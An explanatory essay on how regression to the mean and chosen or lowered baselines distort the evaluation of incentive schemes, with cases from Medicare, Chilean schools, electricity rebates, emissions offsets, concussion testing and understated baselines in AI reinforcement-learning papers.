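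In the other test, the researchers started with the real penalty window and looked at the same hospitals in the years before it. *Does Regression to the Mean Explain the Decline in Readmissions*, a conference abstract of the study, explains that chance should make penalised hospitals look better in earlier years just as it does in later ones. A penalty cannot improve a hospital's past results. The researchers found similar changes in both directions. Camden's patients showed the same pattern, with fewer admissions before and after the months that qualified them for the trial.

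Joshi and colleagues then compared the changes with those they would expect from regression alone. Regression explained 74.3% to 86.5% of the improvement at penalised hospitals, depending on the condition, and 83.6% to 91.8% of the worsening at the better hospitals. Ody and Cutler calculate that the penalised hospitals still reduced readmissions by about 0.35 percentage points more than the others, which would mean one readmission avoided for every 300 admissions.

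These results concern only the difference between penalised hospitals and the rest. If fear of the penalties had led every hospital to cut readmissions by the same proportion, the ratios would not have changed and the analysis would have shown no effect. Measuring the overall fall in readmission rates is a separate problem, because shortly after the law passed, Medicare began to let hospitals record up to 24 additional illnesses per patient instead of 8. Patients looked sicker on paper, so the same number of readmissions looked like a better result. Ody and other colleagues had estimated that the true decline was about 1.35 percentage points, half of what earlier studies had suggested.

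### Evidence that the penalties had a real effect

In an early version of his study, as Ody and Cutler describe it, the economist Atul Gupta avoided much of the regression problem by using hospitals' shares of poor patients to predict which hospitals the policy would affect most. He then checked whether those hospitals reduced readmissions more. Medicare's formula originally made no allowance for patients' poverty, although poorer patients return to hospital more often, so hospitals in poor areas were more likely to face penalties. A hospital's share of poor patients doesn't depend on whether it had a lucky or an unlucky three years, so a group chosen this way should have roughly average luck at baseline and regress little afterwards.

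The early estimate, a reduction of about one percentage point, was roughly three times what Joshi and colleagues' results imply. Gupta (2021), in *Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals*, attributes two-thirds of the observed fall in readmissions to hospitals' responses to the penalty, and also finds fewer deaths from heart attacks. An earlier abstract, *The Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals* (2018), gives several reasons to think the penalty caused the fall. Readmissions began to fall when the penalties began, and hospitals under strong and weak pressure had shown similar trends before that. Readmissions between 31 and 60 days after discharge, which carried no penalty, hardly changed.

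Only about half of Gupta's effect came from better care. The rest was not noise either, but came from hospitals becoming more selective about which returning patients they admitted. When their own recent patients came to the emergency department within 30 days of discharge, hospitals became much less likely to readmit them and more often kept them "under observation", which does not count as an admission. They did not do this with patients recently discharged from other hospitals, presumably because admitting those patients carried no penalty.

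Ziedan and Kaestner dispute the larger claim. They reconstructed the published version of Gupta's method, which uses hospitals' readmission rates in 2006–07 to predict who would later face a penalty. The method works only if hospitals with high and low rates in that year would have followed the same trend without the policy. Ziedan and Kaestner found that, for heart attack and heart failure, the trends had already diverged up to three years before the penalties began. The pneumonia data passed this check but had problems in another. Gupta had reported no such divergence, so they disagree about the data as well as the method.

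Slow regression could produce such a divergence. Measuring hospitals in 2006–07 and starting the comparison later removes the effect of luck that lasts only a year. But if hospitals' true levels also drift, those with high rates in 2006–07 will keep moving towards the average for several years, including some time after the penalties began.

Ziedan and Kaestner also doubt that effects of this size are possible. In their reconstruction, a penalty reduced heart attack readmissions by 31%. One review had classed only about 27% of readmissions as preventable, and an official advisory body put the share at 11%. Hospitals would therefore have had to prevent more than all the readmissions judged preventable. Trials of ways to reduce readmissions, including the one in Camden, give little reason to believe hospitals could do this.

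Ziedan and Kaestner's own method relies on the shape of the penalty, which is zero for any ratio up to 1 and then rises steadily. If penalties change what hospitals do, the relationship between a hospital's ratio and its later readmissions should also bend at 1. Regression to the mean should not cause such a bend, because a hospital at 1.01 has had almost the same luck as one at 0.99. They conclude that the policy had little effect. Their method can detect extra effort in response to a larger penalty, but not effort that all hospitals made because the programme existed.

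Results for later years are more favourable. *Association Between Financial Incentives in Medicare's Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program* covers 2016 to 2019 and attributes only about a third of the improvement associated with larger incentives to regression to the mean. But Medicare sets larger penalties for hospitals with more excess readmissions, so the hospitals with the most money at stake were also the ones expected to regress most. The reliability of the remaining two-thirds therefore depends on how well the study adjusted for regression.

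In 2019, Ody and Cutler judged that the programme had probably had a small, favourable effect. Given what Ziedan and Kaestner found later, that judgement looks reasonable but optimistic. It is fairly clear that most of the extra improvement at penalised hospitals, which had been the most persuasive evidence for the programme, would have happened anyway.

### Chilean schools on either side of a cut-off

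A cut-off for entry can provide a comparison group without random assignment. Chile's 900 Schools Program, or P-900, gave extra resources to schools whose average test scores fell below a set level. Chay, McEwan and Urquiola (2005), in *The Central Role of Noise in Evaluating Interventions That Use Test Scores*, found that conventional methods overstated the programme's effect because schools had qualified partly through temporary bad luck.

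Comparing the treated schools' gains with those of all other schools makes the exaggeration slightly worse, because the untreated schools regress in the opposite direction. In the earlier example of 1,000 imaginary schools, the worst hundred gain 6.3 points without any help, while the other 900 lose an average of 0.7. If a programme for the worst hundred raises their true levels by 2 points, they will gain 8.3 points and the others will still lose 0.7. An evaluator who subtracts one change from the other will report an effect of 9 points.

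Chay and colleagues instead used a regression-discontinuity design, which compares schools just below the cut-off with schools just above it. The entry rule treats these schools very differently, although their baselines, and the luck in them, are nearly the same. In the imaginary example, the cut-off is at about 47.2 points. Without a programme, a school at 46.7 would gain 4.8 points on average and a school at 47.7 would gain 4.4. With the programme, the first school gains 6.8, which is 2.4 more than the second and close to the true effect of 2. The evaluator can remove most of the remaining error by fitting a line to the scores on each side and measuring the gap between the lines at the cut-off.

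With this design, Chay and colleagues found that P-900 had raised test scores, but that regression to the mean had led many people to believe the gain was much larger than it was. An evaluator who noticed the regression and dismissed the whole gain as noise would also have been wrong, and might have helped to close a programme that worked.

The method needs a lot of data. Only about 17 of the imaginary schools lie within a point below the cut-off and 19 within a point above it, so the difference between their average gains has a standard error of about 2.6 points, which is larger than the effect itself. Evaluators can include schools further away, but the estimate then depends more on whether they have drawn the right lines. The estimate also applies only to schools near the cut-off. The schools with the lowest scores, which a government may most want to help, have no similar untreated schools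 to be compared with.

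## Paying for measured improvement

Under a one-sided payment, which rewards measured gains but charges nothing for measured losses, a payer can spend a lot of money on noise even if it includes every case and not just the worst.

Suppose a government pays each of the 1,000 imaginary schools from the earlier example for every point by which its score rises from one year to the next. No school's true level changes. The noise in each year's score has a standard deviation, σ, of 6 points, which gives the yearly change a standard deviation of √2σ, or about 8.5 points, as before. Half of the schools rise, half fall, and the average change is zero. The government pays for the rises and ignores the falls, which amounts to replacing every negative change with a zero before taking the average. For a normal distribution centred on zero, that average is the standard deviation divided by √(2π):

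average one-sided payment with no real change = √2σ / √(2π) = σ / √π ≈ 0.56σ

When σ is 6, the government pays for about 3.4 points per school on average. The roughly 500 schools whose scores rise are paid for an average of 6.8 points each, and the others get nothing. At $1,000 a point, the government pays about $3.4 million in total, even though no school has actually improved.

The rule also gives a weak incentive to improve. If every school's true level rose by 2 points, the average payment would rise by only 1.1 points, from 3.4 to 4.5. A school that improves gets nothing if bad luck pushes its score below the baseline that year.

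A more accurate baseline removes only part of the waste. If the government averaged each school's scores over many earlier years, the noise in the baseline would almost disappear, but the government would still pay the average school for 0.4σ, or 2.4 points, of apparent improvement caused by noise at follow-up.

If a government charged schools for falls at the same rate as it paid for rises, the charges to unlucky schools would cancel the payments to lucky ones. It would pay nothing on average when schools had not changed, and 2 points on average for a real gain of 2. But about half of the unchanged schools would get a bill, averaging 6.8 points, and many organisations would refuse such a contract or could not survive it. The charges and payments would also balance only if the schools had average luck at baseline, which they would not have if they could choose to join after a bad year.

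### The likeness to a financial option

A call option gives its owner the right to buy a share at a fixed price on a later date. If the share is then worth more than that price, the owner gains the difference. If it is worth less, the owner does not buy and loses only what the option cost. Options on volatile shares are therefore worth more, because a bigger rise increases the profit, but a bigger fall doesn't increase the loss.

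A one-sided improvement payment resembles a share option, with the baseline as the fixed price and the follow-up as the later share price. Doubling the noise doubles the value of the payment. The comparison is imperfect because an option's contract states its fixed price exactly, while a baseline is itself noisy. That extra noise makes the payment even more valuable. Investors also have to buy their options, whereas the schools paid nothing for the chance of a payment.

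*Option Pricing* (Friedberg and colleagues, 2013) calculates what an insurer should charge for the option in a shared savings contract, which gives a medical practice or hospital group part of the savings when its patients cost less than expected. Few of these contracts make the provider pay an equal share of an overrun, so insurers can end up "paying for volatility". The data covered 77,364 members of a commercial health plan, whose costs varied so much that only half of the most expensive fifth of patients in 2009 were still in that group in 2010.

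The researchers simulated providers with between 500 and 60,000 patients by drawing patients at random, creating 10,000 providers of each size. Each provider's target for 2010 was its 2009 costs raised by the average growth for all providers, so any saving against the target was due to chance. When providers kept half of their savings and paid nothing for overruns, the insurer lost an average of $225 per patient (3.1% of total costs) on providers with 500 patients and $23 (0.3%) on those with 60,000. The noise in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of patients, so 120 times as many patients should cut the loss to about an eleventh, close to the simulated result.

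Friedberg and colleagues suggested that insurers charge this expected loss as an entry fee. Small providers could then take part without risking a large bill, but luck would still strongly affect each one's result. After paying the fee, 31% of the 500-patient providers would make a profit without changing anything.

The fair fee also depends on how much the contract really saves. If it led providers to cut costs by 2%, the fee would fall to zero for all but the smallest providers, because the insurer's share of the real savings would cover its losses from random variation. This is a good argument for one-sided payments in general, since a payer can reasonably accept some waste if the incentive works. But the payer needs to know roughly how much it is wasting.

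### Small schools at both ends of the ranking

Some payers reward only the largest gains. These rewards go mostly to small units, whose scores are noisier. The median American elementary school has 69 pupils per grade, according to Kane and Staiger, so a handful of unusually able or unruly children can move its average.

Suppose that half of the 1,000 schools are small, with noise of 8 points a year, and half are large, with noise of 4 points. These figures would fit if the large schools tested four times as many pupils and all of the noise came from differences in which children were in the year group. Again, no true level changes. Yearly changes have a standard deviation of 11.3 points in the small schools and 5.7 in the large ones. About 48 of the 50 schools with the largest gains will be small, as will about 48 of the 50 with the largest falls. Small schools might therefore seem better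 at helping children progress to someone who visited only the prizewinners, and worth closing to someone who inspected only the schools with the largest falls.

A school needs a gain of nearly 15 points to get into the top 50. A large school that truly improved by 5 points would have about a 4% chance of a prize, while a small school that had not changed would have nearly a 10% chance. Kane and Staiger likewise conclude that in real accountability systems, rewards and penalties for schools at the extremes mainly affect small schools and give large ones little reason to try harder.

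The contrast may be smaller in practice than in this example, because some disturbances, like the barking dog, affect every pupil at once and do not average out. But size is only part of the problem. Kane and Staiger estimated that 74% of the variance in yearly changes was temporary. If changes are normally distributed around zero, a one-sided payment would then cost about twice as much as one that could somehow reward only lasting changes.

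They still thought accountability systems could be worthwhile. Even in states with generous bonuses, a school's reward for raising its pupils' performance was small compared with what the pupils might later gain in the labour market.

### Medicare's shared savings

A payer can allow for size by requiring a larger gain from small units before it pays them. The Medicare Shared Savings Program does this in contracting with accountable care organisations. These are groups of doctors, and often hospitals, that take joint responsibility for the cost and quality of their patients' care. In January 2025 the program had 477 such groups caring for 11.2 million people, an average of about 23,000 per group (CMS, 2025).

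A group's baseline is its "benchmark". DeLia, Hoover and Cantor (2012) describe the original version in *Statistical Uncertainty in the Medicare Shared Savings Program*. CMS averaged the group's spending per patient over the three previous years, weighting the latest year 0.6, the middle year 0.3 and the earliest 0.1. It adjusted for how ill the patients were, raised the older figures in line with national growth in spending, and added the growth it projected for the coming period. To limit the effect of a few catastrophic cases, it capped each patient's counted spending at the 99th percentile. If the group then spent less than the benchmark, the difference was its measured saving.

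CMS pays a group only if its savings reach a minimum rate, which depends on the number of patients if the group faces no penalties. DeLia and colleagues reproduced CMS's minimum rates by assuming that one patient's yearly spending has a standard deviation of 2.15 times the average. For a group of n patients, the noise in the savings rate is 2.15/√n, which is 3.0% of spending for 5,000 patients and 1.0% for 50,000. The minimum for 5,000 patients was 3.9%, or 1.28 times the noise, which a group with no real savings has a 10% chance of reaching. CMS accepted only a 5% chance at 20,000 patients and a 1% chance at 50,000, where the minimums were 2.5% and 2.2%.

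Groups could choose between two versions of the contract. In the one-sided version, a group kept up to half of its savings and paid nothing for overspending. In the two-sided version it kept up to 60%, but paid 40% of any losses, and the threshold was 2% in either direction for groups of every size. Using these rules, DeLia and colleagues calculated how often chance would lead to the wrong result:

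| Patients | Contract | Paid with no real savings | Not paid despite real savings of 3% | Not paid despite real savings of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | One-sided | 10% | 62% | 36% |
| 5,000 | Two-sided | 26% | 37% | 16% |
| 20,000 | One-sided | 5% | 37% | 5% |
| 20,000 | Two-sided | 9% | 26% | 2% |
| 50,000 | One-sided | 1% | 20% | 0.2% |
| 50,000 | Two-sided | 2% | 15% | under 0.1% |

The one-sided thresholds protect Medicare much better than they protect small groups. DeLia and colleagues used average spending of $11,762 per patient. At that level, a group of 5,000 patients that really saved 3% would save about $1.8 million, but more often than not it would receive nothing. DeLia and colleagues warn that the rules may discourage small groups that expect real but modest savings. A lower threshold would help these groups, but it would also reward more groups that had saved nothing.

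The thresholds save Medicare less money than the 10% figure suggests. A group that passes the minimum shares in the whole saving from the first dollar, so the undeserved payments that remain are large. A one-sided group of 5,000 with no real savings would receive about $157,000 on average, compared with about $357,000 under the same formula without a threshold. The threshold therefore prevents four-fifths of the undeserved payments but only 56% of their cost.

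The two-sided contract still favors the group, which keeps 60% of apparent savings but pays only 40% of apparent losses. A group of 5,000 that saves nothing has a 26% chance of a reward and the same chance of a penalty, but on average it comes out about $115,000 ahead. At equal rates the average would be zero. Even a group that really saves 2% has a 9% chance of having to pay a penalty.

These calculations treat the benchmark as exact, although luck affects it too. If spending in the three baseline years were as noisy as in the year being evaluated, and independent of it, the noise in the savings rate would be about 21% larger. A one-sided group of 5,000 with no savings would then have about a 14% chance of being paid. But many patients stay with a group for years, and those who are expensive in one year tend to be expensive in the next, which makes the comparison less noisy. DeLia and colleagues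 mention both effects but do not estimate the net result.

### How the Medicare rules have changed

CMS's *Shared Savings and Losses, Assignment and Quality Performance Standard Methodology* (2026), which gives the rules for 2025, still sets the minimum savings rate for one-sided contracts at 3.9% for groups with 5,000 patients and 2% for those with 60,000 or more. Two-sided groups can now choose no threshold, a fixed one of up to 2%, or one that depends on their size, but the same threshold must apply to savings and losses. One-sided groups can receive at most 40% of savings, and two-sided groups at most 50% or 75%. Groups on the 50% rate pay 30% of their losses.

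Under contracts that began in 2024 or later, CMS also lets some groups with low revenue receive half the usual share of savings that fall short of the minimum. This addresses the complaint that small groups get nothing for modest savings, but it also means that more of them are paid for luck. In DeLia and colleagues' model, a one-sided group of 5,000 that saved nothing would now have a 50% chance of some payment instead of 10%, and its expected payment would be a little over 60% higher.

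In July 2026, CMS (2026) proposed raising the 50% share to 60% for groups at the highest level with that share, and CMS says its final rule in November raises the rates for eligible groups. If such a group went from 50% to 60% while still paying only 30% of its losses, the gap between reward and penalty would widen from 20 percentage points to 30. With no threshold, noise alone would then be worth one and a half times as much to the group. CMS's stated aim is to attract more groups to contracts that seem to save Medicare more, and the extra real savings may well be worth the cost.

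The benchmark has also changed. It now accounts for spending in the group's region and credits the group for savings made under an earlier contract, because those savings would otherwise make its next target harder to meet. *Accountable care groups welcome final 2027 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule* (Payerchin, 2026) reports that the credit for earlier savings rises from 50% to 75% starting in 2027.

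Noise cannot explain most of the money the programme pays out. In 2024, according to CMS, 75% of the 476 groups earned a total of $4.1 billion, and Medicare still saved about $2.5 billion compared with the benchmarks. If no group had saved anything and the benchmarks were right on average, at most about half of the groups would have earned a payment, even with no thresholds. So either many groups saved money or many benchmarks were too high. Luck largely cancels out over hundreds of groups, but a fault in the benchmark formula does not, so we cannot tell which explanation is right from the size of the total. The same doubt applies to the record saving for 2025 reported in *Medicare Shared Savings Program saved $2.5B last year* (Minemyer, 2026).

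### Rebates for using less electricity

Some electricity companies pay households for improvement over a baseline. A household is about as small a unit as a payer could choose, and its electricity use is about as noisy. When a company expects very high demand, often on a hot day, it announces a peak-time rebate. Each household then earns money for every kilowatt-hour (kWh) by which its use in the peak hours falls below its baseline, and there is no penalty for going above it.

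The company has to estimate how much electricity the household would have used without the rebate. *Spillover as a Cause of Bias in Baseline Evaluation Methods* (Todd, Cappers and colleagues, 2019) describes one of the better methods, "4-in-5". The company takes the five most recent weekdays, excluding holidays and earlier rebate days, and keeps the four on which the household used the most electricity. The household's average use in the peak hours of those four days is the unadjusted baseline. If the household used more or less in the hours before the peak on the rebate day than in the same hours of the four earlier days, the company raises or lowers the baseline by the difference. This adjustment mainly allows for the weather.

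Keeping only the four highest days makes the baseline subject to some regression to the mean. If a household's use varied only by chance, the baseline would be up to 0.3 of a daily standard deviation too high. But rebate days tend to be hotter than the earlier days used for the baseline, which makes it too low, so the two errors partly offset.

The economist Severin Borenstein objects that rebates reward unpredictable people. His *Peak-Time Rebates* gives the example of two customers, each with a baseline of 50 kWh and a rebate of 60 cents per kWh. Catherine carefully cuts her use to 45 kWh on each of two rebate days and earns $6. Max happens to be out on one of the days and uses 20 kWh, but on the other he stays home with the air conditioning turned up and uses 70 kWh. His average is also 45 kWh, but he earns $18, because he gets a rebate for the 30 kWh he was under his baseline and pays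 no penalty for the 20 kWh he was over it.

The same thing happens across many households even if none is as erratic as Max. Suppose that peak-hour use in each of 1,000 households varies by chance with a standard deviation of 5 kWh, and that the baseline is a plain average of four ordinary days. Averaging makes the baseline less noisy, but the difference between it and the rebate day still has a standard deviation of about 5.6 kWh. If 100 households each make a real cut of 5 kWh and the other 900 do nothing, the true reduction is 500 kWh, but the company pays for about 2,560 kWh. About 78% of the money goes to the 900 households that did nothing, and each kWh really saved costs the company just over $3 instead of 60 cents.

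Borenstein says that Frank Wolak and others have found in practice that most customers who earn rebates are "free riders" who would have used less anyway. The rebate also fails to motivate many of the rest, because on a typical rebate day nearly half of customers are so far above their baseline that they have no chance of getting below it. Using one kWh less saves them only the ordinary price of electricity, perhaps 20 cents. Borenstein would instead charge everyone more for electricity at peak times and less at other times. This pricing needs no baseline, and Catherine and Max would save the same amount.

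A household cannot lose money from a rebate, so a company can enrol everyone automatically. In a case about Duke Energy Kentucky, the Kentucky Attorney General's *Attorney General's Responses to Commission Staff's Data Requests* make this argument on behalf of a witness, Alvarez. Peak pricing may persuade each participant to cut more, but when customers have to sign up for it, usually fewer than one in ten do. Alvarez expects a rebate for all customers to produce a larger total cut, and agrees that it could benefit many people on low incomes. In the example of 1,000 households, if 5% signed up for peak pricing, those 50 households would each have to cut 10 kWh to match the rebate's 500 kWh.

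The argument is strong if the alternative is a scheme that hardly anyone joins, but the noise still costs money. Borenstein points out that customers pay for the rebates through slightly higher prices on all other days. Some supporters see rebates as a step towards peak pricing, but Borenstein doubts this because people used to being paid for saving electricity may resent paying peak prices.

A company that pays rebates for noise can also pay too little for real savings. Todd and colleagues compared the 4-in-5 method with a randomised trial of peak pricing in Sacramento, which covered 23 high-price days over two summers. They identified the savings people make at other times as a major source of error. For example, someone who joins the scheme may set the air conditioner a few degrees higher every afternoon to avoid having to think about it again. That lowers use on the baseline days, so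 the reduction on the high-price day looks smaller than it is. If a company paid rebates on such a baseline, a household that had permanently changed its habits could earn less than one that happened to be out.

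## Choosing or lowering the baseline

Charging for losses as well as paying for gains protects a payer only if baselines are right on average. People who benefit from a low baseline can often get one by joining a scheme after a bad period, picking the least flattering of several measurements, or performing badly on purpose.

Suppose the government in the earlier example pays schools $1,000 for every point they gain and charges them $1,000 for every point they lose, but lets them decide whether to take part after they have seen their baseline scores. As before, noise has a standard deviation of 6 points and no school's true level changes. If all 1,000 schools took part, the government would pay nothing on average. But a head teacher who knows a school well can often tell that this year's score was unusually low. If only the schools that scored below their true level join, there will be about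 500 of them, their baselines will be 4.8 points too low on average, and the government will pay them about $2.4 million. If heads knew only whether their school had scored below the national average of 60, and all the schools below it joined, the government would still pay about $1.4 million. This doesn't require dishonesty, since many heads would join because they thought their school needed help.

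A school can also make its improvement look larger by deliberately choosing a low baseline. If it can take the test several times and submit any one of the scores, the lowest will make its later gains look largest. The lowest of two scores is on average 3.4 points below the school's true level, the lowest of three 5.1 points and the lowest of ten 9.2 points. Using the average of all the scores would remove this bias.

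A school can lower its baseline score on purpose instead of relying on luck, perhaps by telling pupils that the test doesn't matter. If the government fixes the baseline for five years, each point the school gives up in the baseline year could earn it up to $5,000.

Measuring the baseline again corrects for bad luck and for picking a low score, but not for deliberate underperformance. Three schools might each have a true level of 60 and a baseline of 50, one because it had an unlucky year, one because it submitted its lowest score, and one because it told its pupils not to try. If the government tests all three again and uses the new scores, the first two will average 60, but the third can tell its pupils not to try again. The new score has to replace the old one, because otherwise a school could choose the lower of the two. The retest also has to happen after temporary problems, such as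 a disruptive pupil, have passed.

A score that stays low is not proof of cheating, because a school with a true level of 50 would also score about 50 again. To tell cheating from a low true level, the government needs a measurement that the school had no reason to lower, such as a score from before anyone knew about the payments.

### Voluntary schemes attract generous baselines

Medicare's shared savings program is voluntary, and groups of doctors with high benchmarks have the most to gain from joining. Each group's original benchmark reflected its own past spending, regardless of how that compared with other groups' spending. *Using a Modified Next Generation ACO Benchmark Can Improve the MSSP* (Liu, Svoboda and Zhang, 2016) studied 329 groups and found that those with higher benchmarks saved more and earned more. The paper then simulated a correction from another Medicare program, which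 lowers the benchmarks of high-spending groups and raises those of low-spending ones by up to 1.5% in total. Even then, an extra $1,000 in the benchmark was associated with a savings rate about half a percentage point higher, roughly equal to the average group's entire savings rate. Liu and colleagues estimated that the correction would need to be as large as 3.5% to remove this association.

Groups that spend a lot may have more waste to cut, and Medicare wants such groups to join. But some had high benchmarks because of a few unusually expensive years, and their spending would have fallen anyway. The study does not distinguish between these explanations. It also covers only groups that joined, so it indicates how much a generous benchmark was worth but not how many efficient groups stayed away because their benchmarks were tight.

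Emissions offsets have the same problem. A landowner or company in a country without emissions limits earns credits for emitting less than a baseline, then sells them to a polluter elsewhere, who may emit that much more. The baseline is a regulator's prediction of what the seller would have emitted without the scheme. *Scale and transfers in international emissions offset programs* (Van Benthem and Kerr, 2013) analyses what happens when sellers choose whether to take part. The regulator will get some baselines wrong, and sellers whose baselines are too high have the most reason to join.

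Suppose that each of 1,000 forest owners could cut emissions by 5 tonnes at a cost of $5 a tonne, and that a one-tonne credit sells for $10. The regulator's baselines are right on average, but their errors have a standard deviation of 10 tonnes, and the owners know what they would have emitted without the cut. An owner with an accurate baseline makes a profit of $25 from the cut. An owner whose baseline is 10 tonnes too high makes $125. An owner whose baseline is 10 tonnes too low would still be 5 tonnes above it after the cut, so they would earn no credits and stay out of the scheme.

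About 599 owners would join and cut emissions by about 2,990 tonnes, but they would receive credits for about 6,860. If polluters used all of these credits, total emissions would rise by about 3,870 tonnes.

Van Benthem and Kerr consider three remedies: giving less than full credit for each tonne, setting stricter baselines, and setting a single baseline for a whole region or country. In the forest example, they would have these effects:

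| Rule | Owners who join | Tonnes really cut | Tonnes credited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate baselines, full credit | 599 | 2,990 | 6,860 |
| 0.8 credits per tonne | 574 | 2,870 | 5,430 |
| Every baseline 5 tonnes lower | 401 | 2,010 | 3,870 |
| One baseline per 100 owners | 994 | 4,970 | 4,990 |

Partial credit and stricter baselines both reduce false credits, but they also deter owners who would have made real cuts. A shared baseline works much better here. The errors for 100 owners mostly cancel out, so almost every region joins and almost every credit is real. In *Bigger is Better*, an earlier paper on payments for avoiding deforestation, van Benthem and Kerr likewise find that larger units make a voluntary scheme more efficient and cheaper for the buyer.

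The example makes this remedy look better than it is by assuming that the regulator's errors are independent across owners. If the regulator wrongly predicts a high price for beef, it will expect too much forest clearing everywhere, and averaging over more owners will not help. A regional government would also have to find a way to make individual owners cut emissions.

Nobody can observe what a seller would have done without the scheme, so it is hard to measure how many real-world offsets are false. Calel, Colmer and Dechezlepretre (2025) attribute the shortage of good estimates to this difficulty. They studied wind farms because many of them can be ranked, using only a few characteristics, by how attractive they would have been to build without offsets. If a developer builds one wind farm without offsets, it is hard to argue that a more attractive one needed them.

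### The ratchet effect

A target based on past results can discourage good work. *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) models this formally, with an enterprise that weighs the reward for doing well now against the harder targets it will face later. In the Soviet economy, the classic case, planners raised a factory's later targets if it met or exceeded its current one, which gave the manager less reason to make an effort (Bhaskar, *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined*).

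A simple version of the model gives the size of this effect. Suppose a school earns b dollars for each point above its target and pays b for each point below, and that a share λ of any difference is added to the next year's target. An extra point this year earns b now but raises next year's target by λ, the following year's by λ(1 − λ), and so on. If the school discounts future money at a rate r per year, those higher targets cost it bλ/(r + λ), which leaves:

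value of an extra point = b × r / (r + λ)

If a school is paid $1,000 a point, the discount rate is 10% and half of each gain is added to the next target, an extra point is worth only $167 to the school. If this year's score becomes next year's baseline, λ is 1 and the extra point is worth $91. The school gets $1,000 this year and loses $1,000 next year, so it benefits only from having the money for a year.

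This weakens the incentive to do well but doesn't reverse it. But in a year that only sets the baseline, a good score earns nothing and makes the later target harder, so a school that cares only about the money should score as low as it can. Medicare recalculated the benchmarks for shared savings groups every three years, so a group that had cut its spending would face a lower benchmark in its next contract. Liu and colleagues point out that the group's best choice might be to leave before then.

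*Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) tested the idea in an experiment where firms could respond to high output by demanding more or paying less. The ratchet effect was substantial without competition in the labour market, but competition almost eliminated it, whether market conditions favoured firms or workers. Workers who can go elsewhere presumably have less to fear from revealing how much they can do. A school or hospital that depends on a single government for funding is closer to the case without competition.

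Evidence from real companies is harder to interpret. *The Ratchet Effect* (Matejka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer, 2020) uses a model to show that tests in earlier research can find a ratchet effect where there is none. Regression to the mean could cause this error, because it also makes results fall after an exceptionally good year.

### Athletes and concussion tests

Many athletes take a computer test of memory and reaction speed before the season. If they later hit their heads, they take it again, and a score below their baseline suggests they have not recovered. An athlete who wants to return to play quickly therefore has a reason to do badly on the first test. In *Navigating uncertainty*, an interview study, parents worried about this, and one said that people "low ball it on purpose".

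ImPACT, a widely used test, automatically marks a baseline as invalid if certain scores fall outside set limits. *Utility of Repeated Assessment After Invalid Baseline Neurocognitive Test Performance* (2014) followed 156 athletes aged 11 to 22 who had invalid baselines and retook the test within two weeks. On the second attempt, 87.2% got a valid result. Their memory and processing speed scores improved, and they reported fewer symptoms.

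These athletes had been chosen for bad scores, so regression to the mean would have raised many of their results on a second test. Practice and a more serious attitude could have helped too. Most of the invalid baselines were therefore probably due to something temporary, such as a distraction or a misread instruction. Retesting was worthwhile, though only 19% of the athletes with invalid baselines had taken a second test within two weeks.

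The retest could not establish that the athletes were doing their best. Even the valid second scores were below average on several measures, and the proportion with reaction times slow enough to suggest deliberate underperformance rose from 4.5% to 9.6%. Some of these athletes may have been slow on purpose, but others may have been more careful the second time. Of the 20 whose second baseline was also invalid, 7 reported an attention or learning disorder, compared with about a tenth of the whole group, so for some of them the low score may have been an accurate baseline.

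Deliberate underperformance is not always easy to hide. *Sandbagging Baseline Test Performance on ImPACT, Without Detection, Is More Difficult than It Appears* (Schatz and Glatts, 2013) cites earlier research in which 89% of college athletes told to do badly were detected. But people told to do badly may overdo it. An athlete who wants only a slightly lower baseline can make a few extra mistakes and go undetected.

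### Understated starting scores in AI papers

Researchers who develop a training method for AI models usually report how much it raises a model's test score. They also measure the score before training, and a low baseline makes their method look better. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025), in *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, examined seven popular papers on using reinforcement learning to train language models to reason. In most of them, the reported score for the original model was well below its developer's figure or the result of a standardised evaluation. In several, the trained model scored lower than the original model did when properly measured.

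One of the seven, *Spurious Rewards*, had surprised many people by reporting that a model improved at maths even when its rewards were random. The model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the test was MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems. The paper put the original model at about 49%, while the standardised evaluation had put it at 64.3%. If the trained models' scores are left as reported, the higher baseline removes 15 points from every gain:

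| What the training rewarded | Reported gain (points) | Gain from a baseline of 64.3% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 28.8 | about 14 |
| The model's own most common answer | 26.5 | about 11 |
| Wrong answers | 24.6 | about 9 |
| Correct answer to a single example | 24.4 | about 9 |
| Random choices | 21.4 | about 6 |
| Correct format | 16.4 | about 1 |

The other papers had similar problems, according to *Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*, a summary by Baobao Algorithm Notes. One reported that training on a single example raised the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score on MATH-500 from 36.0% to 73.6%, but it had tested the original model with an unsuitable "temperature", the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. In another paper, the original model lost marks for not writing its answers in the expected format. With the usual format, it scored higher than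 the trained model.

Rerunning such an evaluation with the same settings would give about the same low score, just as retesting an athlete who was still holding back would. Unlike the athlete's score, though, the evaluation's low score may come from an honest mistake. Repeating a measurement detects only errors that vary between measurements, so a researcher also has to try other reasonable settings.

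A reader of the critique raised the good objection that better settings might have raised the trained model's score by 15 points too, in which case the original gain would stand. The right-hand column of the table is not a reliable estimate either, because its baseline and follow-up come from different evaluations. Chandak and colleagues agreed that testing both models in the same way would be best, but said they couldn't because the trained models had not been released. They still questioned whether training had improved a model's reasoning if a change of settings could achieve the same score. The reader concluded that the papers did not contain enough evidence for their claims, which is fairer than concluding that the claims were false.

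Some of the gains may have been real but come from the model using an existing ability more often. *Spurious Rewards* found that training led the Qwen model to reason by writing computer code more often, which it could already do before training, as Interconnects describes in *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*. Even with spurious rewards, the share of answers that used code rose from about 65% to over 90%, and accuracy rose along with it. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage or Method?*, link the disagreement over such surprising results to how well a model already suits the task. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports that researchers often evaluate the original and trained models with unequal budgets, for instance by allowing one of them more attempts at each problem.

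### Scores that report the share of a gap closed

Some AI researchers report improvement as a share of the distance between a baseline and a ceiling. One such measure, performance gap recovered, comes from experiments in which a weak model teaches a strong one. As *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) explains, researchers first train a small model on correct answers and measure its score. They then train a large model on the small model's answers, which contain mistakes, and finally train another copy of the large model on the correct answers to see how well it could have done. The small model's score is the baseline and the last score is the ceiling:

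performance gap recovered = (result − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)

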